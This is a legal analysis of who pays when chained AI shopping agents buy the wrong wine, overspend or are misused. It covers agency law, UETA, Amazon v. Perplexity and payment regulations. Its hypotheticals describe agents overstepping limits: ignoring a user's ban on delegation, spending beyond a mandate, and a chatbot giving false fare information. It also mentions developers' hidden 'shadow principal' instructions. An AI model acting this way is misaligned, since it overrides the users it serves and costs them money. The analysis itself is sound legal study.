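The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, calls a program an "electronic agent" if it can start an action or respond to a message without human review. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms, which removes one possible objection to C's order. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, as Ana does at any online checkout. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

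An electronic agent under UETA is a tool, not a legal agent. The drafters' comments leave it to the courts to adapt the definition if programs come to act with real autonomy.

Section 14 addresses the argument that no human agreed to the sale, but not the argument that C was somebody else's program. Under a separate UETA rule, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The shop can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly protects contracts made through electronic agents only if the law attributes the program's action to the person the contract would bind. Signed mandates help as evidence of authority, but somebody still has to decide whether A's decision to use B, and B's decision to use C, were Ana's acts.

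The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed attribution more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a text for legislatures to enact. Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated system's action is. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

Under the model law, the other party also can't rely on a program's action if the program's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known it. Suppose the shop's agent discovers that C accepts any price it sees three times in a row, and sells it a $110 bottle for $1,100. The shop should realise that no customer would want this, so it couldn't hold the customer to the deal. The rule doesn't help with the Sauternes, because plenty of people order sweet wine on purpose,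 so the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Courts had been reaching similar results for decades. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed policy that its computer had reinstated, and attributed the error to the people who programmed and ran the machine. *Quoine v. B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, is closer to Ana's situation because both sides used programs. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, the programs traded at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the majority held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the trader that profited had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what its programmer knew and intended, since the program always responded the same way to the same input. This test would be harder to apply to C, because a language model can respond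 differently to identical requests and nobody at C's provider programmed it to buy Sauternes.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

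The decision has limited force for Ana's case. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts, and it concerned misleading information rather than a contract made by a program. It does suggest that a provider will struggle to blame its agent as if the agent were a separate party. But the chatbot belonged to the seller, Air Canada, and was on the airline's own website, so the tribunal didn't have to work out whose program it was.

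### What would bind Ana if the agents were people

The agency rules are easiest to follow with humans in the chain. Suppose A is an event planner, B is a caterer the planner brings in, and C is a wine buyer who works for the caterer's customers. C's purchase could become Ana's debt in several ways.

*Actual authority* depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. The wording that reaches C therefore matters. If the caterer asked for "wine, $120, Saturday", C could reasonably think that Sauternes would do. C then had actual authority, and Ana owes the shop $110 even though she told the planner she wanted red. The caterer was at fault for leaving out "red", but that doesn't affect the shop's claim against Ana. If the caterer did pass on "red wine for steak" and C ignored it, C had no actual authority to buy Sauternes.

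*Apparent authority* could still protect the shop. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. A grant that comes from Ana and lists "wine" is a good reason to believe C may buy any wine in the shop. But if C ordered $160 of wine under a grant with a $120 limit, the shop couldn't reasonably believe the order was authorized, because it could see the limit. C also can't create apparent authority just by claiming to act for Ana.

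Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, when a principal withdraws an agent's authority, actual authority ends once the agent has notice, but apparent authority continues until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. If Ana cancelled her agent's authority on Thursday and everyone but the shop knew, the shop could probably hold her to an order the agent placed on Friday. The shop would have a weaker case if it could have checked for cancellations in a second but didn't.

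Ana might owe the shop something even if she never suggested that C acted for her. Suppose the shop emails her that C has ordered six bottles in her name, to be engraved with her guests' names. She thinks it's odd and ignores it. If she knew that the shop was relying on a false belief and took no reasonable step to correct it, a rule called estoppel can make her liable once the shop has acted on that belief by engraving the bottles.

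*Ratification* lets Ana adopt, after the fact, a purchase that nobody had authority to make. The law then treats the purchase as if she had authorized it from the start. She can ratify it by saying so, or by conduct that reasonably implies it, such as serving the wine to her guests. She has to know the important facts, so she doesn't ratify the purchase if she believes the bottles are a present from a neighbour. She also has to accept the whole purchase, so she can't keep the wine and refuse to pay. And she can't ratify once the shop has withdrawn from the deal.

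If none of these rules binds Ana, the shop may have a claim against the person who dealt with it. Someone who claims to contract for another person gives an *implied warranty of authority*, in effect a promise that they have the power to do so. If they lack that power, they must compensate the third party for its loss, including the profit it expected to make, even if they honestly believed they had authority. The shop has no such claim if it knew the authority was missing, if the person it dealt with made clear that they were not promising authority, or if Ana ratifies the purchase.

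An agent that makes clear it is buying for someone, but doesn't identify that person, normally becomes a party to the contract alongside the principal. This applies even if the agent had authority to buy, unless it and the seller agree otherwise. If C were a human who bought wine for "customer 58213", C would owe the shop the price along with Ana. Pseudonyms protect buyers' privacy, but this rule would make them risky for whoever buys on their behalf. A provider that a court treated as the legal agent would probably want a term in the sale saying that it is not a party to the contract.

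### When an agent may bring in someone else

The planner needs Ana's permission to delegate her business to someone else. Section 3.15 of the Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent agreed to do for the principal. An agent may appoint one only with actual or apparent authority to do so.

Ana might give that authority expressly. If she doesn't, whether the planner has it depends on what the planner can reasonably think she would accept, which varies with the job and with custom. Most people who hire an event planner expect somebody else to do the cooking, but someone who asks a friend with excellent taste to choose the wine probably doesn't expect the friend to pass the choice to a stranger.

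A properly appointed subagent is an agent of both the person who appointed it and the original principal. The caterer's authorized acts can therefore bind Ana, and the caterer owes duties to both her and the planner. The planner is also responsible to Ana for the caterer's conduct, even if the caterer had excellent reviews. The rule makes sense because Ana chose the planner and can question the planner, while the planner chose and instructed the caterer and was in a position to supervise. If the planner could escape responsibility by outsourcing the work, Ana would lose protection through a decision she may not have known about.

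Likewise, if the caterer validly appoints C, the caterer is responsible to the planner and Ana for C's conduct. This resembles the chain of contract claims that Tomašev and colleagues proposed for AI agents, but here Ana also has a direct relationship with every subagent. If the caterer went bankrupt, she could still pursue C for breaking C's own duties to her.

Co-agents, by contrast, work for the same principal, and one isn't responsible for another's actions merely because both are involved. An agent can appoint a co-agent if the principal has authorized it. Suppose the planner introduces Ana to a florist, Ana agrees to hire the florist, and the florist takes instructions from her. The planner may be responsible for a careless recommendation, but not for every problem with the flowers. If the planner had promised to supply the flowers as part of the job and passed the work to the florist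 without telling Ana, the florist would be a subagent.

Software providers can influence which rule applies by how they design a single screen. If A sends the catering to B without telling Ana, B looks like a subagent. If A displays "Connect to B?" and Ana presses a button, A's provider can argue that she appointed B herself. Telling her about B is an improvement, but she might unknowingly lose her claim against A's provider for B's mistakes.

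### Ana's chain in three cases

To apply this to software, a court has to decide who occupies the planner's position. It could treat the programs as tools, or it could treat the companies that provide them as the agents. In the second case, A's provider would be Ana's legal agent, B's provider would be a subagent, and C's provider would be a subagent appointed by B's provider.

Whether a provider is a customer's legal agent depends on the facts of their relationship, not on what they call it. Many providers will deny being anyone's agent, and their terms will probably describe them as software suppliers. But a company that offers to find goods, negotiate and spend a customer's money looks a lot like an agent. Nobody at A's provider knew about Ana's dinner or agreed to put her interests first, though, so a judge could reasonably decide either way.

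The table assumes that C's $110 order was within every spending limit and that Ana hasn't yet drunk the wine.

| What Ana did | If the programs are tools | If the companies are legal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed hand-overs | She owes the shop | She owes the shop, and A's provider answers to her for B's and C's conduct |
| Said nothing | She probably owes the shop, if C counts as a tool she was using | It depends on whether A's provider could reasonably assume she would accept helpers, and on what the shop saw |
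| Forbade hand-overs, but A's provider advertised partner agents | She may owe the shop anyway, because A's disobedience is a malfunction | She probably owes nothing unless the shop can trace its belief to her; C's provider may have to pay |

#### She allowed hand-overs

Ana's mandate permits two hand-overs, so it covers C. Under both approaches, she must pay the shop for wine within the limits, but the approaches differ in whom she can turn to afterwards. If the programs are tools, she has no claim under the subagent rule and must rely on the provider's terms and consumer law. If the companies are her agents, she can hold A's provider responsible for B's failure to pass on the word "red", even if that provider chose B carefully.

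#### She said nothing

If the companies are legal agents, the result depends on what Ana could have been expected to accept. A's provider would have a strong case that she is bound if A's setup page clearly explained that partner agents would do some of the shopping and she carried on. The case would be much weaker if A looked like one assistant from one company, especially because C was choosing the wine and not just placing an order.

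If A's provider had no authority to appoint helpers, the shop would have to rely on apparent authority. It might argue that shopping agents commonly use other agents, so a mandate that doesn't forbid this implies permission. In late 2026 that argument looks weak, because chains of independent agents are still rare. It will get stronger as they become common, so in five years Ana's silence could count as permission. The June draft of Senator Warner's bill would rule out implied permission by requiring her express permission.

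If the programs are tools, her silence may hardly matter, since nobody needs permission to let one tool operate another. A court might treat C as part of the equipment Ana set in motion when she gave A the job. It might equally find that B's provider was using C and that Ana was only B's customer. Section 14 of UETA is consistent with either finding, and so is UNCITRAL's phrase about the person who uses the system.

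#### She forbade hand-overs, but A's provider advertised them

Suppose Ana typed "do this yourself and don't involve other agents", but A passed the work to B anyway. A's provider was advertising its "network of trusted partner agents" at the time.

If A's provider is Ana's legal agent, it has broken its duty to follow her lawful instructions, and neither B nor C had actual authority. Apparent authority has to be traceable to Ana. The shop might argue that it had seen the advertisements and believed C was acting for her, but the advertisements are statements by A's provider.

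The shop has a better argument. A principal can create apparent authority by putting someone in a position that usually carries certain powers. A company that appoints a purchasing manager, for instance, normally can't use a private rule against buying paper to get out of a paper order the manager placed. The shop could say that Ana did much the same by choosing an assistant well known for using partners and letting it act in her name. This argument works only if the shop knew that A was involved and what A usually does.

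Where Ana put the ban also matters. If her signed mandate does not allow hand-overs, a shop that checks it will see that C has no authority, and a shop that skips the check can hardly claim it reasonably believed otherwise. If the ban exists only in her chat with A, the shop cannot find out about it.

If the shop's argument fails, the shop could claim against C's provider for breach of the implied warranty of authority. C's provider would then try to recover the money from B's provider, and B's provider from A's, the company that ignored the instruction. This result seems fair, but reaching it would involve three companies in a dispute over $110.

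Treating the programs as tools could be much harsher on Ana. A acted against its user's instructions, which looks like a malfunction, and under the Restatement's comment the user bears the consequences of a malfunction. Ana would therefore have to pay for a purchase she had expressly prohibited. A court could avoid this by holding that B's provider was C's user, in which case B's provider would have bought the wine and Ana would owe nothing.

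Ana can still lose a good defence by opening the bottles. If she opens them knowing what they cost and who ordered them, then under the companies approach she has ratified the purchase. A court that treated C as a tool could reach much the same result by holding that she accepted the goods through her conduct.

### What the scholars disagree about

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues for using agency law to guide the governance of AI agents. One example is a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. This raises the questions of which methods the instruction permits, when the agent must ask for consent, whether it can delegate to other agents, and who is liable if it causes harm. Agency law has dealt with these questions for centuries, and economists have studied the same problems as conflicts between people who delegate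 work and people who do it. Both fields help identify what goes wrong when an agent knows more than its principal, has wide discretion or serves somebody else.

Kolt argues, however, that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might fail with agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. A human wine buyer may behave well to earn a commission or avoid being sued, but neither motive applies to C. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability. The argument holds even if C isn't a legal agent, as long as the questions posed in agency law are the right ones to ask about C.

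In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl put more faith in software engineering. They argue that the ways programs interact already provide means of disciplining AI agents, perhaps more effectively than rules discipline people. A human buyer can ignore a $120 limit, but a payment service can enforce it by refusing C's $160 order before any money moves. They also want users to be able to prevent or correct an agent's actions. They oppose giving AI agents legal personhood and hold that humans are responsible for what these agents do.

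Their argument is strongest for limits that a program can check and weaker for instructions like "a wine that goes with steak". Muruaga's gateway tests showed that an agent can do harm even with permissions it legitimately has. Engineering also can't determine which of two innocent parties should pay when a check fails.

Christina Lee calls a developer whose hidden instructions steer a user's agent a "shadow principal". Agency law looks for the person who controls the agent, so A's provider could easily look like a second principal with more control than Ana has. Under the Restatement, a human agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business unless the principal consents, and the agent must disclose every important fact when asking for that consent. If A's provider is Ana's legal agent, these rules would apply to a secret commission from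 the wine shop. If the provider merely supplied a tool, it might not owe her this duty of loyalty.

Others hold that AI agents can't perform an agent's duties, because loyalty and consent require a mind. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin come close to this view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They assume that current AI programs don't have intentions the way people do, and argue that the law should hold the people and companies behind those programs to objective standards of conduct. This approach also has a practical advantage, because if C could owe duties itself, its provider could tell Ana to take her complaint to C, which is roughly what Air Canada tried.

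Against this, Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law could usefully treat some programs as legal agents without making them persons in every respect. A tool's user may have to accept whatever the tool does, but an agent's authority has limits. Suppose that C, through some fault, buys $5,000 of wine from a shop that never asked to see C's grant. The order would seem to count as Ana's if C is her tool, but if C is her agent, the shop has to show that it reasonably believed C had the authority to spend that much in order to hold her to it.

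Few of these writers would want C itself to pay for the wine, so whether C is a legal person matters less than it seems. They disagree more about whether limits on authority should protect a user from a program's mistakes, and whether a company that runs the program owes that user loyalty. A court could give Ana both protections by treating the companies as her agents, without deciding what C is. Desai and Riedl differ from Kolt mainly over how much of the problem engineering can solve before a dispute reaches court.

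### When the user agrees but the platform objects

Even if Ana has clearly authorized her agent, the shop may not want to deal with it. The leading US case on this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

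In March 2026 the trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon's refusal was decisive, whether or not its customers had let the assistant into their accounts.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on August 4. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes:

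1. The user tells the assistant to find a product.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser, on the user's own computer, exchanges data with Amazon.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's opinion that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the user was accessing Amazon with the assistant's help. The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

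In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case that had seemed to help Amazon, the same court held a company liable for continuing to operate on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the judges in Amazon's case distinguished that decision because it focused on authorization and assumed that the company was accessing Facebook's servers. They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an AI-assisted browser.

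The Restatement takes the same view of software. This view helped the provider a great deal because, if the assistant is the user's tool, the user performs the legally important act. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could then sue Perplexity's users instead.

Amazon could probably try to sue, at least for breach of contract. In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The judges also declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law. Losing a contract claim can be expensive. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, which won an important CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit over collecting public data from LinkedIn. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and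 a permanent injunction.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10 and left the August ruling in place. Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). That accusation could matter a lot because the August ruling depends on what Perplexity's servers did. No court appears to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December.

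Amazon was also blocking Meta's Muse by then. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message that access by an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta had said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Under the message's wording, the customer is the one who breaches the contract. Ana could therefore give her agent valid permission to buy something and, by doing so, break her own agreement with the shop.

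Ana's chain would also be harder to defend than Comet under the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit's ruling protects an assistant that works through the user's browser, which might describe A if it runs on Ana's phone. But C contacts the wine shop from its provider's servers. Ropes & Gray warn that such a system may get a different result, because a court could decide that the provider, rather than the user, is accessing the site. If the shop had told C's provider to stay away, Ana's permission might not protect the provider.

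A ban on agents doesn't necessarily cancel a sale that has already happened, though. If the shop knew that C was an AI agent but still took the $110 and sent the wine, it would have trouble arguing that there was no contract. Ana would have the same trouble if she cited the shop's ban to avoid paying.

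## Dividing the loss when a purchase goes wrong

Even if Ana owes the shop for the wine, she may not end up bearing the cost. Her bank may have to refund her, the shop may have to repay the bank, and the companies behind the agents may have claims against one another. The result depends on how she paid and on what went wrong, so it helps to follow three different failures:

- **Over the limit.** C orders 12 bottles at $18 each, or $216 in all, against its limit of $120. The shop has Ana's card on file, which the first version of AP2 allowed for, so no wallet company checks the payment. The shop receives C's grant but doesn't compare it with the order.
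- **The wrong wine.** C spends $110 on Sauternes that the shop won't take back. Ana asked for red wine to go with steak. A passed that on, but B shortened it to "wine".
- **The stolen key.** A thief copies C's private key and Ana's grant, orders $120 of wine and has it sent to an empty flat.

### What a bank has to refund

Two federal regulations cover most consumer payments in the US. Regulation E applies to debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, and Regulation Z applies to credit cards. Both limit what consumers can lose to unauthorized payments, but they define "unauthorized" differently. In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) covers cards and bank transfers together.

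| Rules | When a payment is unauthorized | Most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Someone else made it without actual authority, and the consumer got no benefit | $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it; up to $500 if she is slower; possibly more if she ignores a bank statement for over 60 days |
| Regulation Z | Someone else made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | $50 |
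| PSD2 | The payer didn't consent to it in the agreed way | Usually €50, but everything if she was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud |

In a US dispute, the bank has to prove that the payment was authorized. The big card networks go beyond the law and promise that cardholders won't pay for unauthorized purchases at all, subject to some conditions.

An exception in Regulation E matters a great deal for agents. A payment doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave her card, password or other means of access to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The official commentary applies this even to someone who exceeds the consumer's limits. So a woman who lends her brother a debit card for $50 of groceries has no claim against the bank if he spends $500. The commentary on Regulation Z has a similar rule for credit cards.

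It isn't clear whether Ana has "given" her card to a "person" when she connects it to A. Software isn't a person, but both regulations count companies as persons, so her bank could argue that she gave the card to A's provider. Ana would have a stronger case if she had used a payment token that works only with C's key. Regulation E defines a means of access as something the consumer can use to make payments, so she could argue that the token isn't one because she couldn't use it herself.

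PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank is telling customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. A bank's terms can't remove rights that federal law gives consumers, but if a customer gives an agent her password, the exception to those rights may already have much the same effect. JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents from shopping with credit card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

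#### Why apparent authority matters

Regulation Z refers to apparent authority, which protects a seller who reasonably relies on appearances that the buyer created. A US appeals court applied this rule in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). Towers gave its jet fuel credit card to a pilot, who was supposed to use it only for certain flights but charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. The fuel sellers had no way to know about the restriction, so the court held that the pilot had apparent authority and that the $50 cap didn't protect Towers.

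C's grant differs from that fuel card because the shop can read the limit in it. However, AP2 normally hides the payment ceiling from the shop, which puts the shop in much the same position as the fuel sellers. Hiding the ceiling protects Ana's bargaining position but could weaken her claim for a refund, unless the wallet company enforces the limit before the payment goes through.

#### The European rules

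Under PSD2, a bank normally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and its record that someone used the card doesn't by itself prove that the customer consented. If the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, which combines two independent checks such as a phone and a fingerprint, the customer usually pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

PSD2 also has a rule that could suit open mandates. A customer can reclaim an authorized payment made through the seller, such as a card payment, if she didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to ask. Ana could argue that $216 was more than she expected for wine, though the bank might point to the $600 in her mandate. EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for PSD2 in November 2025, but it doesn't apply yet.

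### Following the money

#### C spends $216

Suppose the card on file is a credit card. Ana's bank pays the shop $216 and adds it to her bill. She disputes the charge and can withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates. She argues that C had no authority to spend $216 and that the shop could see the limit. The bank replies that she let an agent use her card, and that the commentary makes her responsible if the agent exceeds its authority.

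If Ana wins, the bank refunds her and tries to recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, the card networks' procedure for reversing a payment. The traditional grounds for a chargeback include fraud, processing errors and goods that never arrived. Overspending by an agent doesn't clearly fit any of these, so the bank could bear the loss. If the chargeback succeeds, the shop will want its wine back. The shop would have a weak claim against C's provider, because the shop ignored a limit it had received.

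If the bank wins, Ana pays the $216 and has to complain to A's provider. That provider could claim against B's, and B's against C's, if their contracts allow it.

Ana is probably worse off with a debit card. The money has already left her account, and Regulation E itself contains the exception for people she has given access to.

She also can't serve all 12 bottles and then call the purchase unauthorized, because she would have benefited from it. If she keeps the wine and everyone agrees that she should pay no more than the $120 limit, someone else has to bear the remaining $96.

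#### C buys the wrong wine

The payment rules help Ana much less here. C had permission to spend $110 on wine, so the payment was authorized under both US regulations. Regulation Z also covers goods that a buyer refuses because they don't match the contract, and a credit card customer can sometimes raise a complaint about the seller as a defence against her bank. Neither protection helps Ana, because the shop sent exactly what C ordered and did nothing wrong.

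The shop keeps the $110, the bank has no reason to refund it, and Ana has a bottle she didn't want. Her remaining claims are against the providers. A's terms of service may exclude responsibility for bad choices, and she has no contract with B's provider, whose agent dropped the word "red". Even a good claim may not be worth pursuing for $110. So under current US law she will probably bear the loss unless a company chooses to reimburse her.

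Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan's global head of merchant services, told Payments Dive that "the rules here are not fully formed yet" and that it isn't clear who has to fix the problem if an agent buys something nobody asked for.

Ana would be better off in the EU because of consumer law rather than payment law. Consumers there can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and an ordinary bottle of wine isn't among the exceptions. The shop's no-returns policy wouldn't bind her. She might have to pay for return delivery, but she wouldn't lose the $110.

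#### A thief uses C's key

The thief had no authority from anyone, and Ana got no wine. With a credit card, she should get the full $120 back. With a debit card, federal law could leave her with part of the loss if she is slow to report it, though the network's promise may still cover her. The two-day reporting period starts when she learns of the theft, which helps her because C's provider may know about it long before she does.

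The bank then tries to recover the $120 from the shop through a chargeback. If it succeeds, the shop loses both the money and the wine. In online sales, the merchant usually bears the loss from a fraudulent card payment. But if the buyer's bank confirmed the buyer's identity through an extra check such as 3-D Secure, the loss usually stays with the bank.

C's provider failed to keep the key secure but has so far paid nothing. To recover money from it, the shop or bank would have to sue it or rely on a contract with it. The shop can also argue persuasively that C's signature was valid and that it made every required check, but network rules based on the extra check may not count verifying a mandate in the shop's favor.

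### What the companies promise

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* contains the most direct promise to cover the wrong wine. The company announced its Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026 as something it would offer in the future. According to the published terms, the cover would work like this:

- It applies to US credit cards that American Express issues.
- The agent has to be registered with the company and use its developer kit.
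- The agent has to send American Express the purchase intent that the customer authenticated.
- The purchase has to deviate from that intent.
- The customer first has to try to return the goods, if that is possible.
- The cover can include the full price and other reasonable costs that the error caused.

The company may refuse claims where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can also change the terms at any time and has not yet published the full version.

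If Ana's authenticated intent specified "red wine", she would have a good claim, because Sauternes is white. If it specified "a wine that goes well with steak", American Express could call that subjective. Tearsheet's *Micro Case Study* illustrates the coverage with an agent that is asked for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and books one beside a busy street. The example seems optimistic, because "quiet" is hard to verify without an agreed noise level.

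Because C made the purchase, C may need to be registered and to send American Express what Ana originally approved. If B passes on only "wine, $120", American Express has no evidence of a mistake. The cover also doesn't apply if A misunderstood Ana and she approved "white wine" without noticing.

In October 2026, American Express followed this with an Intelligence Framework, its recommended method for capturing and authenticating a customer's intent. The card issuer would have access to that intent before the agent completes the purchase, and the intent would continue to act as a control afterwards (Zerucha, 2026, *AMEX, Marqeta, Visa, PayPal Among Giants Announcing Fintech Products And Partnerships*). Early access is more useful than evidence that arrives with a complaint, because the issuer could decline a $216 order if the customer had authorized $120.

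American Express can make such a promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it often both issues the card and runs the network. Thousands of banks issue Visa and Mastercard cards, so someone would have to decide which banks or merchants should pay for an agent's mistakes.

OpenAI promises less. According to Wagman, its terms for ChatGPT Wallet leave deliveries and returns to the merchant and preserve the user's existing rights to dispute card payments. The terms cover a bottle that never arrives but add little if the bottle was a bad choice. This may be defensible for now because the user sees and approves every purchase, but it will be harder to defend if OpenAI lets agents buy within limits set in advance.

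#### AP2's table of failures

AP2's first version contained a table meant to illustrate how companies could allocate liability. The version of the table on the project's website lists six kinds of failure and the evidence relevant to each, but doesn't say who should pay. Its introduction calls it a guide and leaves binding rules to the payment networks.

Two of Ana's three failures fit it badly:

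| Ana's case | Closest scenario in the table | Evidence the table suggests | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | The agent buys something that violates the user's signed conditions | The signed conditions and the final order | Well |
| The wrong wine | The agent picks the wrong item, with or without the user's approval | The order the user signed, or her signed conditions | Badly, because Ana never approved the order and it broke none of her signed conditions |
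| The stolen key | A fraudster takes over the user's account | Signs of how the user logged in and signed | Partly, because the thief took C's key and never touched Ana's account |

The same document suggests that responsibility should nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on an AI agent only if the agent got an important decision wrong. Since an agent can't pay, "agent" here has to mean its provider, but providers aren't on the list of those who would normally pay.

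Version 0.2 has no such table, and it puts dispute resolution outside its scope. It does state more precisely what each party has to check. A card network could build on this by making any party that skips a required check pay for the resulting loss. AP2 doesn't impose that penalty itself.

*ADRP*, an internet draft from April 2026, proposes a dispute process that works with AP2's mandates. An agent can flag a problem, but only the person or company it acts for can file a binding dispute, which requires a fee. An arbitrator then decides whether the money goes to the seller, back to the buyer or partly to each. This depends on somebody holding the money until the dispute ends, and a small seller might not want to wait that long for payment.

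### Suing the providers

If payment rules and company promises don't help, Ana could sue. For a negligence claim, she would have to show that a provider owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her loss. US courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, which could block a negligence claim against B's provider, the one that seems most obvious to sue. Ana's contract is with A's provider, which passed on her request correctly.

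Product liability fits even less well, because it covers defective products that injure people or damage property. It could matter if C ordered a dessert containing peanuts for a guest with an allergy, but the loss from the Sauternes was only financial. US courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not the price of an unwanted bottle.

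California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Baker McKenzie, they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether others share the fault. B's provider could argue that C should have asked which colour Ana wanted, but not that B's software acted autonomously.

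AB 316 doesn't give Ana a new claim. It can also limit her defense, because she used an AI system too. If the shop sued her for damage her agent caused, she couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent acted autonomously either.

#### When no human chose the combination

Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that AB 316 and similar rules assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer. In Ana's chain, A chose B and B chose C while the software was running, and no person decided that the three programs should work together. AB 316 stops each company from blaming the AI, but it doesn't determine which company should pay.

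Srinivasan tests three existing doctrines on such chains and finds problems with each.

Under the component parts doctrine, a company that supplies a sound part for another company's product usually isn't liable for a defect in the finished product, unless it had a substantial role in that product's design. The doctrine suits a carmaker that chose its brakes years in advance. But A's provider may never have heard of C, so it is hard to call that provider the assembler of a product that includes C.

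An employer is also responsible for what employees do as part of their jobs, including many acts it never approved. Srinivasan therefore goes a little too far in arguing that this responsibility requires someone who authorized the specific action, and that the link breaks when software delegates across companies. A simpler obstacle is that the three providers look like independent contractors, and a business usually isn't liable for a contractor's carelessness.

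Finally, a court could treat the providers as joint wrongdoers and divide the loss among them. To work out how much each provider contributed, it would need records of what passed between the agents at each hand-over. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require those records and to require that each agent have an identity that can be traced to its developer.

A's provider should bear some responsibility even if nobody chose to combine A with B and C, because it decided to sell an assistant that hires other companies' agents without asking. It could have limited the assistant to approved partners or insured providers. This is a good reason to consider one of Srinivasan's suggestions, presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise. Srinivasan's other options are joint and several liability, under which each company can owe the full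 amount, and liability in proportion to fault.

### Five rules on the same figures

To compare the possible rules, suppose a court or arbitrator would divide the fault as follows:

- For the $96 overspend, half goes to the shop and half to C's provider.
- For the $110 Sauternes, 10% goes to A's provider for not checking B's work, 60% to B's for dropping "red", and 30% to C's for buying non-returnable wine without asking.
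- For the $120 theft, 75% goes to C's provider and 25% to the shop for accepting an unfamiliar address.

The percentages are invented, and real ones could be disputed. In the table, A, B and C stand for their providers, and the amounts show how much of the loss each party bears after all claims are resolved.

| Rule | Over the limit | The wrong wine | The stolen key | The wrong wine if B's provider has closed |
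|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user pays | Ana $96 | Ana $110 | Ana $120 | Ana $110 |
| The first provider answers for everyone below it | C $96 | B $110 | C $120 | A $110 |
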